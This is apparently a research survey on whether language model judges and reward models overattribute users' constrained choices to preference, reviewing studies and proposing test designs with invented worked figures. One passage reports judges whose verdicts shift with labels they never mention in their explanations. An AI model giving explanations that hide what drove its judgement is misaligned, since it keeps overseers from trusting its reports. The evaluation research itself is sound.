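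In one experiment, the prompt described a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. It gave each contestant's strength, the percentage of that strength they used, and the resulting force. A contestant with a strength of 5 who makes an 80% effort produces a force of 4, as does one with a strength of 8 who makes a 50% effort. People give more credit to the weaker contestant, who tried harder, when the lift succeeds, and more blame to the stronger one when it fails. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 treated contestants who produced equal force about equally.

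Across 55 scenarios, a formula based only on force fit the three models' ratings better than any of six alternatives. For GPT-4, the formula's correlation with the ratings was 0.71 when the lift failed and 0.82 when it succeeded. People's ratings were best fit by a formula that combined actual effort with how easily more or less effort could have changed the result, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.90. When asked how large a bonus each contestant should get, GPT-4 gave ratings for successful lifts that correlated at 0.95 with the force formula, while people's ratings correlated at 0.97 with effort.

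In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues extended the test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force again best explained most models' judgements. The models disagreed with people mainly about failed lifts, where larger models came closer to human judgements. For successful lifts, even some small models matched people's ratings well, partly because force and effort are often correlated.

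The models rated what people achieved with little regard for what they were able to do. That looks like a failure to allow for a constraint, but the prompt stated each person's effort, so the models did not have to infer who was trying. They may have given more weight to results when they awarded credit. A manager can likewise know that a new employee worked harder than an experienced one and still pay the bonus to whoever sold more. A test of discounting would have to leave the effort percentage out of the prompt and ask how much each contestant wanted to win.

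### Choosing between explanations

In two further studies, models explain people's behaviour, but these studies are the least informative about constraint. Raj and colleagues used 400 templates to create about 140,000 prompts about people who succeed or fail, for example at winning a mathematics competition. The model chooses whether to explain the outcome by effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The score is the probability it gives to effort and ability minus the probability it gives to difficulty and luck, so a positive score means the model attributes the outcome more to the person than to the situation. If it gives 0.4 to effort, 0.3 to ability, 0.2 to difficulty and 0.1 to luck, the score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

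The models tended to attribute success to the person and failure to the situation. But Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three main models, favoured difficulty and luck as explanations for both, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B favoured effort and ability. Scores also varied with the identity of the person in the prompt, most clearly with gender.

The stories don't include a constraint that would help a careful reader judge how much to credit the person, so there is no correct score, and a high score is not evidence of overattribution. The explanations that count as personal also provide little evidence about preference. A night-shift worker may be very good at a job she dislikes, and an accurate explanation of her success would still mention ability. The study does raise the possibility that a judge would discount the same constraint for one person and not for another. Average results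 could hide this, because too much discounting for one group could cancel out too little for the other.

Malberg and colleagues found every bias they looked for in at least some models, including their "fundamental attribution error", but their score for this error does not directly measure whether models neglect constraints. It only compares the answers a model gives as actor and as observer in two versions of a question about a management decision. The score is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance, and lies between -1 and 1.

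Distances of 6 and 3 would give a score of 0.5 or -0.5 even if both answers reasonably accounted for the situation, and two distances of 6 would give 0 even if both ignored it.

### How much discounting the evidence supports

Language models can take constraints into account when they infer what a person prefers. GPT-4o ranked forced choices as weak evidence of preference when it was given the full list of options and reasoned before answering, and small models contain some usable information about whether a person acted freely. A capable model judge therefore probably would not treat an assigned essay exactly like a freely chosen one.

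None of these studies measures how much language models discount constraints. For comparison, Jones and Harris found that their students kept about half of the attitude gap when the writer had no choice. The blame results can't provide this measurement for language models because they don't separate too much allowance from too little, and the team results concern what people deserve.

If models do overattribute, the results on candies and shocks suggest looking at judges that must return only a number for an assigned essay. Models agreed with people much less when they had to answer immediately, as these judges do. Even the best results came from a task that listed the alternatives and pointed out when there were none, and these judges would not have that help.

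## Would an evaluator notice a constraint when it scores a response?

Most of the studies described so far asked models questions about people. A reward model only scores replies, so any overattribution would show in how it scores reply A relative to reply B. Reply A tells the night-shift worker that night work clearly suits them, and reply B asks whether they would like to move to day shifts.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, sorts reward models into those that output only a score, those that write a critique, and those that do both. Before reaching a verdict, an evaluator that writes a critique can note that the user had no other offer.

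### One score for everything in the reply

Differences in tone, length and fluency can outweigh the effect of the clause "it was the only offer" on the replies' scores. Suppose, as a simplification, that a reward model adds up points for separate qualities, and that reply A gets 0.8 points more than reply B for warmth. Reply A also includes a guess about the user's tastes. It loses no points for the guess if the user picked nights over a day job, but loses 0.3 if the night job was the only offer. Reply A then leads by 0.8 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The constraint narrows the gap, but the reply that ignores it still scores higher, so training would still push the chatbot towards replies like A.

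The scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the guess. A reward model might give lower scores to any reply to a gloomy message about having no choice of job. If replies A and B both lost a point, the constraint would have changed the scores without any discounting. Training would not correct this, because the penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores.

This also limits what a reward model can learn from its training data. Each comparison is between two replies to the same message, so none compares reply A's lead when the night job was the user's only offer with its lead when the user turned down a day job. The model has to learn that difference by generalising from many unrelated conversations, only some of which involve constraints.

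### Labels from people who overlook the constraint

A reward model could learn the bias from its annotators, who are probably as prone to it as the readers in the essay experiments were.

Suppose 70% of annotators pick reply A when the user chose nights freely, which gives reply A a lead of about 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry formula. When the night job was the only offer, a quarter of annotators take this into account and pick reply A only 30% of the time, while the rest overlook it and pick as before. Overall, 60% pick reply A, and its lead falls to about 0.41. The lead is halved, much as the attitude gap was among Jones and Harris's students, but the reward model still scores the wrong reply higher.

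No published study appears to have measured how often annotators overlook constraints like this one. Annotators may also find it easier to compare replies than to guess an attitude, because reply B's mention of day shifts reminds them that the user might want such shifts. If the labels come from a language model judge instead, the reward model could likewise learn the judge's errors.

### Shortcuts that skip the user's message

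Reply A could also win without anyone misjudging the constraint. If warm, confident replies usually win in the training data, a reward model can learn to give such replies high scores largely regardless of the user's circumstances.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) list 12 biases of this general kind, including preferences for longer, more assertive or more flattering responses. They tested 11 judges that write out verdicts and 7 that output scores, and found significant biases in both groups. Reply A would benefit from several of these biases, since it states its guess confidently, sounds cheerful and approves of what the user has done.

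Zhou and colleagues distinguish between bias, where irrelevant features affect the evaluator's score, and error, where the evaluator misjudges the quality of the response. In their terms, a reward model that treated the user's acceptance of their only job offer as a sign of preference would be making an error, even though psychologists call the human version a bias. Either problem would make Reply A's score too high, but more training on cheerful wrong answers might fix only the bias.

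Shortcuts can also do better than guessing on the data that researchers use to check evaluators. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple classifiers on features of the responses, such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters, without the user's message. On the four of their five public data sets that contain pairs of responses, the classifiers picked the preferred response 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. In RewardBench, whose designers tried to remove the advantage of long responses, always picking the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

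An evaluator could therefore agree with people on two thirds of the MT-Bench votes without any information about the user's situation, so good agreement is weak evidence that it takes constraints into account. The result does not show that reward models rely on these shortcuts. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and the patterns did not carry over well between data sets in the two cases Chen and colleagues could check. Data sets can also be built to resist these shortcuts. RM-Bench, which tests each pair across several writing styles, had the lowest figure, 54.7%.

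### What the underlying language model contributes

A reward model may be able to notice constraints because developers build it from a language model already trained on a lot of text about jobs and why people take them. The probing experiments suggest that even small models carry usable information about whether someone acted voluntarily. Preference training might only need to connect that information to the score.

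Reward models use the user's message. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) replaced each prompt with a generic instruction and rescored the same responses. With the original prompts, a model's average score for the responses to each prompt correlated with people's average ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. With a generic instruction, the correlation fell to between -0.03 and 0.15. But replacing the whole prompt is a crude change, which a model could detect by checking whether a reply is on topic, and replies A and B are both on topic.

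Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, made a finer change by adding a sentence about why the user was asking. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee table book or from someone who wanted to rework the jokes to offend people. Five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, scored five styles of response, from a flat refusal to a full answer. For requests that looked harmless, most of the reward models favoured full or partial answers when the motive was innocent and refusals when it was malicious.

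This is good evidence that one sentence about the user can outweigh large differences in tone and length, but the result may not extend to constraints. Developers train reward models to penalise help with harmful plans, and some of the malicious motives mentioned blackmail or fraud outright. Training data probably includes far fewer examples of users who took the only job they could get.

Zheng and colleagues also had 480 people act out such requests and rate the responses. The kind of refusal people minded least was "partial compliance", a general answer with no usable detail. It lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points on a 7-point scale compared with a full answer, while a flat refusal lowered it by 3.5. But the evaluators often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal.

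That disagreement is not necessarily a fault in the reward models, since people preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with malicious intent. But a reply that users dislike would not necessarily get a low score. For example, the reward model could favour reply A even if a night-shift worker was annoyed to read that nights clearly suit them.

The users' ratings also suggest a problem with using such reactions as labels. The style of the response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the motive on its own explained 0.04%. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn far more about style than about the user's situation.

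Two other studies suggest that the effect of context depends on the test. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), researchers gave judges extra information explaining a user's request before asking whether it was safe. The information consistently helped on one data set but had no significant effect on another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five reward models scored 0.42 to 0.59 on a set of moral questions with one prompt template and 0.69 to 0.79 with another. A reward model that ignored "it was the only offer" in one format might therefore respond to it in another.

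### Small edits that should change the verdict

A model can have information about a constraint and not use it when evaluating something. Chen and colleagues argue that the same happens with the strength of a claim. Other researchers had found that language models represent claim strength internally, but the judges in Chen and colleagues' main experiment often failed to react when it changed. Chen and colleagues did not examine those judges' internal representations, so the judges may never have detected the change.

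The experiment asked judges whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, as reply A does. The researchers made small edits to the claims. Some edits made a claim stronger, and others changed only its formatting, formality or word order. After three human annotators checked the effect of each edit, 246 edits remained that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. The judges gave grades, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge at which it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

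On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst at 9.3%.

| What the edit did | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extended the claim to a neighbouring subject | 44.5% |
| Removed the conditions under which the effect occurred | 37.9% |
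| Restated one observation as a lasting property | 35.8% |
| Widened the population | 29.9% |
| Added a word such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removed a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Changed only formatting, formality or word order | 2.9% to 8.4% |

Removing a condition is like dropping "it was the only offer" from an account of why someone works nights. Restating one observation as a lasting property is like going from "took a night job" to "is a night person", which is the inference at issue in correspondence bias. For 19 of the 45 examples of this second kind of edit, most of the human annotators also did not agree that the new sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Chen and colleagues attribute this to weak edits by the model that wrote them, though some readers may not notice that going from one observation to a lasting property is an inference.

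The figures may understate how well reward models would detect these edits. Most of the judges were small or cheap models, and a judge that lowered its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off was counted as missing the edit, whereas even a slight drop in a reward model's score would affect training. But the edits changed the claim and left the evidence alone, while in the night-shift case the reply stays the same and the evidence for it, the user's message, changes. An evaluator that is less sensitive to changes in the user's message than to changes in the reply would do worse on constraints than on these edits.

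### Facts about a user that should not count

Some chatbots remember what users told them in earlier conversations, so an evaluator has to decide whether a reply uses those facts properly. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 403 scenarios. In one, a user insists on an online-only college course because their working hours are unpredictable. Their hours later become regular, and they say a course taught partly in person is fine. A reply that still filters for online-only courses treats an expired constraint as a current requirement.

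The evaluator reads the whole history and one reply, then labels the reply as making appropriate use, too little use or too much use of what the user said. On a shared set of 100 scenarios, two human annotators each identified 34 of the 36 replies that made too little use (94.4%). Kimi K2.5, the strongest evaluator with published results, identified 23 (63.9%). Claude Opus 4.6 was also tested, but its individual results were not released.

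People had no such advantage in catching overattribution, which makes too much use of what a user said. The annotators caught 62.5% and 50.0% of these errors, while Kimi K2.5 caught 70.0%. Kimi K2.5 was also more critical in general, criticising 26% of the good replies, compared with 4% and 7% for the annotators. Still, if careful readers miss almost half of these errors, ordinary preference labels may do little to discourage replies like A.

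One type of error in the benchmark closely resembles reply A. In one example, a parent planning a birthday party says budget is not a concern, but the reply keeps costs low because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. The four evaluators with published results caught between 63% and 91% of these unsupported inferences. The errors were probably easier to catch because the instructions told the evaluators to count acting on an unstated preference as an error, and the replies stated the inference openly.

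The evaluators also caught about 75% of these errors when they saw only the final request and the reply, without the earlier conversation, so they must often have been objecting to the reply's wording. Such an evaluator might mark down reply A just as much when the user had turned down a day job, which made the guess fair, as when the night job was the only offer.

Evaluators found it harder to judge how much a preference should count. In another scenario, a user with severe social anxiety needs one-on-one appointments and adds that she would prefer a female practitioner if possible. The reply makes the practitioner's gender the main consideration. Evaluators caught only 11% to 43% of errors like this, in which a reply treats a weak preference as a strong one. They would have to make the same kind of judgement about a constraint that leaves some room to refuse.

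Highlighting the relevant parts of the history raised Kimi K2.5's overall success rate only from 66.5% to 70.5%, and the other evaluators gained even less, so finding the facts was apparently not the main difficulty. The students in Gilbert and colleagues' study likewise remembered the embarrassing topics well but made little allowance for them.

The benchmark mostly tests constraints on what a user can do next, such as having to collect a child from daycare by 5:30, and does not test what a past choice reveals when the user had no alternative. A reply could offer a plan that fits perfectly around a user's night shifts and still wrongly imply that the user enjoys them.

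Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues also compared rating replies separately with judging them side by side. When judges rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5, the better reply got the higher rating in 63.0% of pairs and the two tied in 35.9%. When judges saw both replies together, they picked the better one 89.0% of the time. A reward model learns from side-by-side comparisons but scores each reply on its own, so it lacks the contrast that helped these judges. Its finer scores would break most ties, but for replies A and B, the difference in warmth could easily determine which one scores higher.

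## How could the bias be tested directly?

The closest published experiment uses money instead of essays. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In one study, the models read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with three similar choices. Those people gave up money to get Tenits, so they presumably liked Tenits. In a second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice reveals very little about whether they liked Tenits, because almost anyone would take the larger amount.

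The models then made their own choices between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies. They leaned towards whichever currency people had taken about as strongly in the second study as in the first. In every GPT-4o answer the researchers reviewed, the model had inferred that people preferred that currency, apparently without accounting for the amounts.

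The prompts encouraged this inference by telling the models that people "tend to treat them differently" and describing every choice as something people "prefer". The main measure was also what the models themselves would choose. A direct test of overattribution needs neutral wording, a question about the person who chose, and a standard for how much the models should infer. The design below is a proposal that nobody appears to have run, and the results in its worked examples are invented.

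### A test for judges

The researcher first recruits people to write short essays on a local question, such as whether a town should ban cars from its main street on Saturdays. The writers privately record their own views. Some then choose which side to argue, and a coin toss assigns a side to the rest. Writers can refuse to write, and the researcher counts the refusals.

A language model judge reads an essay and a sentence saying whether the writer chose the side they argued or was assigned it, then estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that the writer supports the ban. The judge sees every essay twice, in separate conversations, once with each description. The essay is the same both times, so only the description can change the judge's answer.

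| Average estimate | Essay for the ban | Essay against | Attitude gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free condition | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Assigned condition | 65 | 35 | 30 |

The discount is the share of the free gap that disappears:

discount = 1 - (assigned gap / free gap)

Here it is 1 - 30/60, or 50%, about the same as for Jones and Harris's students. The right discount is usually below 100%, because some opponents of the ban would refuse to argue for it. Suppose supporters and opponents are equally common. If a share s of supporters and a share o of opponents would write the essay in favour, and the reverse holds for the essay against, Bayes' rule justifies a gap of

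(s - o) / (s + o)

The judge's 60-point gap in the free condition would be justified if 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents chose to write the essay (s = 0.80 and o = 0.20). If 96% of supporters and 85% of opponents would write it when told to, the justified gap is only 6 points, so the judge should shrink its gap by 90% when the essay is assigned. Its actual gap in that condition is 30 points, which is 24 points too large.

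The researcher can get s and o from the refusals. With 200 assigned writers, half of them asked to argue against their own view, the researcher could estimate the justified gap to within about 5 points. Comparing the recorded views of the writers who finished would be simpler but much less precise.

The researcher should vary the strength of the constraint, because a test with only one constraint can't distinguish a judge that reasons well from one that just halves every estimate. The compliance figures in this table are hypothetical, and real ones would come from asking people to write under each instruction.

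| Instruction to the writer | Supporters who comply | Opponents who comply | Justified gap | Right discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose either side | 80% | 20% | 60 | 0% |
| The teacher suggests a side | 87% | 47% | 30 | 50% |
| A coin decides, but writers may ask to swap | 92% | 67% | 16 | 74% |
| A coin decides, with no swapping | 96% | 85% | 6 | 90% |
| A coin decides, and refusing means failing the course | almost 100% | 99% | under 1 | 99% |

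A judge that always discounted by half would be right about the teacher's suggestion and increasingly wrong further down the table.

The researcher should also run a version without the essay's text, in which the judge reads only that a coin toss assigned Dana to argue for the ban and that she handed the essay in. This removes whatever the text reveals about Dana, such as how hard she tried, and any direct effect of the text on the judge. A judge that has just read 200 words in favour of a car ban might give a higher number without inferring anything about Dana. Critics have raised a similar objection to the experiment where GPT-4o wrote essays, calling GPT-4o's attitude shifts "context window effects". Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer them in *Reply to Cummins et al*.

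If the assigned gap drops from 30 to 6 when the essay is missing, the text caused most of it. If it stays at 30, the judge is inferring Dana's view only from the fact that she did the assignment. People also make allowance for an assignment when they haven't seen the text. In *Informational source, implicational value, and the attribution of attitudes*, participants saw another observer's guess about a writer instead of the essay, and the guess influenced them more when the writer had chosen what to argue.

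Another version stops after the coin assigns Dana a side but before she starts writing. She has done nothing, so the correct gap is zero. A judge that still produces a gap is probably just associating Dana with the position in the prompt.

### A test for reward models

A reward model can score replies that make different guesses about a user, although it can't estimate Dana's views. For the night-shift case, the researcher writes two messages. In the free version, the user was offered a day job and a night job at the same pay and took the night job. In the constrained version, the night job was the only offer. The researcher also writes two replies that give identical advice but explain the user's choice differently. One says the user took the job because they like nights, and the other says they took it because of their circumstances. The reward model then scores each reply to each message.

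| Score | Liking reply | Circumstance reply | Lead of the liking reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free message | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Constrained message | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both replies score lower under the constrained message, but that drop has no clear meaning. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen et al., 2026) points out that scores under different prompts aren't guaranteed to share a scale. The leads can be compared because each is a difference between two scores under the same prompt.

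The measure is the difference between the two leads, 1.2 - 0.9 = 0.3. If the reward model gives the liking reply an extra point for sounding warm, both leads rise by 1 and the result is still 0.3, so a general tendency to score one wording higher doesn't affect the measure.

The constraint lowers the liking reply's lead only slightly, from 1.2 to 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would be expected to prefer the liking reply 77% of the time without the constraint, and still 71% of the time when the user had no alternative.

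That 71% could come entirely from warmth, so it does not prove overattribution. To measure the inference itself, the researcher can add users who took day jobs and replace the two replies with one that says nights suit the user and one that says days do. Suppose the nights reply leads by 1.4 when the user freely chose nights and trails by 1.0 when the user freely chose days, a gap of 2.4. If it leads by 0.8 when nights were the only offer and trails by 0.4 when days were the only offer, the gap is 1.2. That is half as large, so the discount is again 50%. Any preference for one reply's wording cancels out here too.

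This test works best with constraints that almost nobody would resist, because no formula converts a justified probability into a justified score. Nearly everyone who needs work would take their only job offer, whatever hours they prefer, so the second gap should be close to zero.

Some problems don't cancel because a reward model's preferences can change with the prompt. Demir and colleagues note that a model might favour a warm tone under one prompt and a plain list under another. It might also favour sympathy whenever a user sounds unhappy. The circumstance reply sounds more sympathetic, so it would do better under the constrained message even if the model had ignored the lack of alternatives. The researcher could check this with an equally gloomy free message, perhaps one where the user's rent has just gone up.

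Shared wording could have the same effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists word overlap between a query and its response among the shortcuts that reward models may use. If the constrained message and the circumstance reply both contain "only offer", the model might reward the repetition. A good control is a free message that uses the same words about somebody else: "A day job was my brother's only offer, but I had two and took the night one."

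Researchers have used similar measures to study superficial features of replies. *DynaCF* (2026) restyles the better reply while keeping the prompt fixed, then records whether that reply loses its lead and how much the lead changes, ignoring the direction of the change. A test for overattribution must also record the direction, because a constraint should shrink the lead of the reply that attributes the choice to liking, and a model that increased that lead would have a different fault.

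Raw leads also can't be compared across models. In a gender bias test described in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, the average size of the score difference was 0.002 for one reward model and about 27 for another, largely because they use different scales. The discount avoids this problem because it is a ratio. The 77% and 71% figures are still affected by scale, since they are meaningful only if the model's scores fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The researcher should therefore also report how often the liking reply wins across many scenarios. Each scenario needs several phrasings, because adding an explicit instruction to the prompts changed 9% to 32% of the individual decisions in the gender bias test.

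### Models that know the experiment

Language models' training data includes accounts of the Castro essay study. A model might repeat the students' mistake by reproducing the reported result, or avoid it by applying the study's lesson. Either way, a test using those essays would reveal little about how the model treats an ordinary user.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a set of psychology experiments for language models that separates some of these possibilities. Each experiment has a named version, in which the prompt identifies the study, and a blind version, which presents the same task as routine work. Each experiment is also available with either its textbook content or invented content of the same structure.

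One of the experiments is Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. In the model version, scripted participants give the wrong answers. With the textbook lines, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed in 0% of blind trials and 83.3% of named trials. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it conformed in 39.2% of named trials. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

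On gpt-oss-120B, the named version alone would suggest that the model conforms more than people do, and the blind version alone would suggest that it doesn't conform at all. The essay test should therefore cross the same two factors. Half the prompts would say that they come from a famous study of attitude attribution. Within each half, half the prompts would use the familiar Castro essays and the rest would use the unfamiliar car ban essays. Only a gap in blind prompts with unfamiliar content would be good evidence about ordinary use.

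Naming a study is a much stronger cue than letting a model recognise it. *CogGym* (2026) showed models the materials of 175 published experiments and asked for the title of each paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29 right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 5. Recognition did not seem to affect how closely the models' answers matched people's. Similarly, two models in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) usually identified the Trust Game, an economics experiment, but failed to reproduce its results. Recognition may therefore be a minor problem, but the researcher can easily check for it by asking the judge, after it has given its estimate, whether it knows the study.

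PsyAgentBench also shows how refusals can be miscounted. In an experiment on favouritism between groups, gpt-oss-120B declined to answer in up to 23.8% of trials, depending on the condition. The researchers' software first counted these refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes. A judge might also decline to guess Dana's view, and "I can't tell" is a good answer when a coin chose her side. Discarding such answers would leave only the runs in which the judge guessed, and could make the assigned gap look too large. The researcher should count them separately, and compare prompts that allow them with prompts that demand a number.

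### Answers that barely vary

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 of the 28 studies in *Many Labs 2* on GPT-3.5. The essay experiment was not one of the 14. They ran each study about 1,000 times but could not analyse six as planned, because nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question. In one, all 1,040 runs preferred a kiss from a film star to $50, whereas people were split almost evenly.

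Park and colleagues call it the "correct answer" effect when at least 99% of a model's answers to a question of taste or opinion agree, as if the question had a correct answer. Standard statistical tests compare the difference between two groups with the variation inside each group, so they don't work when there is no variation and can give absurd results when there is very little. For one finding that Park and colleagues could analyse, the effect was 9.25 standard deviations in GPT-3.5 and 0.78 in people. This is a reason to report attitude gaps in points on the scale rather than in the standard deviations that Klein and colleagues used for people.

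Models newer than GPT-3.5 have a milder version of the problem. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models to rate the motives of a doctor who had or hadn't reported a colleague's fraud. In two of the four conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the doctor's sense of duty were identical across hundreds of runs.

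The researcher needs more essays and more topics, and should treat the topic as the unit of analysis. More runs won't fix the problem, because they only sample the same model again. Recording the probability the judge assigns to each possible answer would also help. A judge that always prints 50 might still give 60 a higher probability after an essay in favour than after one against, and the probability-weighted average would show the difference.

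Uniform answers can also come from the layout of the question. In one of Park and colleagues' studies, the model identified as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as strongly liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Half of the essay prompts should therefore ask for the chance that the writer supports the ban, and half for the chance that the writer opposes it.

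### Varying the materials and adding people

The sentence about the coin toss should come before the essay in half the prompts and after it in the other half, since the order could affect how a model processes the text. The topics should also include ordinary choices, such as jobs, flats and meals, because few chatbot users write assigned essays. Running the test in at least three languages would help show whether a result depends on English, provided bilingual speakers check that the question about preference means the same in each.

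In each language, 40 topics, two sides, five levels of constraint and two orders make 800 prompts with an essay. The versions without an essay need no second order and add 400. Three languages bring the total to 3,600, not counting the named prompts. A language model judge can rate all of them, but people need to see only a well-chosen sample, as in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which gave the same descriptions of people to models and to human respondents.

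The human group shows whether the new materials produce the familiar bias. If people also discount the car-ban essays by 90%, a judge that does the same hasn't outperformed them. Old data can be a good guide but can't fully replace new participants. When the CogGym researchers repeated 15 experiments with 521 people, the new averages matched the original human results more closely than Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers did. Researchers should compare the gaps between conditions directly rather than rely on correlations. In Wu and Dreher's study, Llama-3.1-8B's average ratings of the doctor's character correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four conditions. Yet it rated a doctor who stayed silent and one who went to the newspapers almost identically (4.09 and 4.08 out of 6), although people clearly favoured disclosure overall.

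People should also check that the two replies in each pair used for the reward-model test are equally warm, clear and helpful. Using several language models for this would be cheaper but riskier. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that combining judges reduces their individual errors but not the ones they share. In that study, judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

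### Checking that the constraint registered

A judge may overlook the coin toss, or it may take the toss into account but correct too little. To tell these mistakes apart, the researcher should ask the judge, after it gives its estimate, who chose the side and whether the writer could have refused. For half the prompts, the researcher should ask these questions in a separate conversation, in case giving the estimate affects the answers. The answers can't replace the estimate, since people in *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior* inferred attitudes even from essays they had dismissed as evidence.

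The judge's written reasons are a poor substitute for these questions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled responses as recent or old, or as written by an expert, a person or a language model. The labels changed judges' verdicts, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their explanations. A judge could likewise take the coin toss into account without mentioning it.

Researchers could also ask the judge, in a separate conversation, what share of the ban's opponents would write the essay if told to. Suppose its estimate is 85% but it still produces a gap of 30 points. With 96% of supporters complying, that gap would be right only if about 52% of opponents complied too, so the judge isn't using its own estimate. If its estimate is 52%, its reasoning is consistent but the estimate is wrong.

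Because a reward model can't answer questions, the researcher can test whether it detects the constraint by scoring two more replies, "You had only one offer" and "You turned down a day job." A model that detects the constraint should favour the first reply under the constrained message and the second under the free one. If it does, but scores the guess about liking nights no lower under the constrained message than under the free one, it probably has the information but does not apply it to that guess.

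### Results for and against the bias

If an evaluator overattributes constrained choices to preference, the gap it assigns should be clearly larger than the compliance figures justify in blind prompts about unfamiliar topics, provided it registered the constraint. The case for bias would be stronger if the gap were still too large without an essay and if the evaluator's discount for the constraint rose too slowly as the constraint became harder to resist. A gap no larger than the compliance figures justify would count against the bias. Several other results would be ambiguous or point to something else.

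| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The free gap is close to zero | The evaluator infers nothing from any choice, so the discount can't be calculated reliably |
| The assigned gap is too large only when the prompt names the study | The model may be acting out a known result |
| The gap is too large only when the essay is shown | The text affects the answer directly, or the judge reads too much into its style |
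| The evaluator fails the check on who chose | It missed the constraint, so the result doesn't show how it would use one |
| The liking reply wins under both messages, but the nights-and-days gap vanishes when there was only one offer | The reward model likes the wording and isn't misreading the choice |

A judge could also overestimate whatever the prompt asks about. Quattrone (1982) gave people a reversed Castro task in *Overattribution and unit formation*, and a version of it can test a judge for this. The researcher would tell the judge that Dana has campaigned for the car ban for years, show it her essay in favour, and ask how likely it is that somebody told her which side to take. If the judge overestimates that too, it generally fails to correct its first answer, and a fix that only made it more sceptical about preferences would leave this second overestimate in place.

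## What would overattribution do to preference data?

Suppose 70% of job seekers prefer a day job to a night job, but 40% of all job seekers, whatever their preference, can get only a night job. The remaining 60% can choose either. Then 70% of that 60%, or 42% of all job seekers, take day jobs, and the other 58% take night jobs.

A developer could turn these records into preference data by assuming that everyone took the job they preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula would then score day jobs 0.32 below night jobs, because ln(0.42/0.58) is -0.32. The true difference is ln(0.70/0.30), or +0.85. A reward model fitted to these records would predict that most people prefer nights, although most prefer days.

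A more careful developer might use a language model judge to find the forced choices, then leave them out. The judge would have to identify 40% of them just for the two jobs to tie.

| Forced choices left out | Day jobs as a share of the remaining records | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | -0.32 |
| 20% | 46% | -0.17 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 52.5% | +0.10 |
| 80% | 62% | +0.48 |
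| All | 70% | +0.85 |

A judge that recognized half of the forced choices as forced would get the order right, but the fitted difference would be only about an eighth of the true difference.

Small majorities are the easiest to reverse. If 90% of people prefer days, the order stays right until 44% of people can't get a day job. If only 55% prefer days, it reverses once 9% can't.

Researchers build preference data from records like these. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) used an online wine retailer's sales and assumed that customers preferred the categories of wine they had bought to the ones they hadn't. They warn that this can confuse exposure with taste, so they give extra weight to comparisons involving wines that customers are less likely to come across. The weights don't vary by customer, so they can't account for some customers having less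 to spend than others.

### Why more records don't help

With 100 job records, the margin of error on the fitted difference is about 0.40, so the developer could not rule out a slight preference for days. With 10,000 records, the margin shrinks to 0.04, and the developer can be almost certain of a conclusion that is wrong.

Nobody can detect the mistake from the records alone, because a forced night job looks the same in them as a chosen one. Day jobs would also have a 42% share if 42% of people preferred days and everyone could get a day job, or if 84% preferred days and half of them couldn't get one. Only information about which jobs were available to people can distinguish these explanations.

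Economists have studied this problem for decades. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) point out that data often omit the options people had. A study of college enrolment, for example, may not record which colleges admitted each student. Their method assumes only that everyone had a known minimum number of options, and it generally gives a range of possible preferences instead of one estimate. If that minimum is one, the data can't narrow the range.

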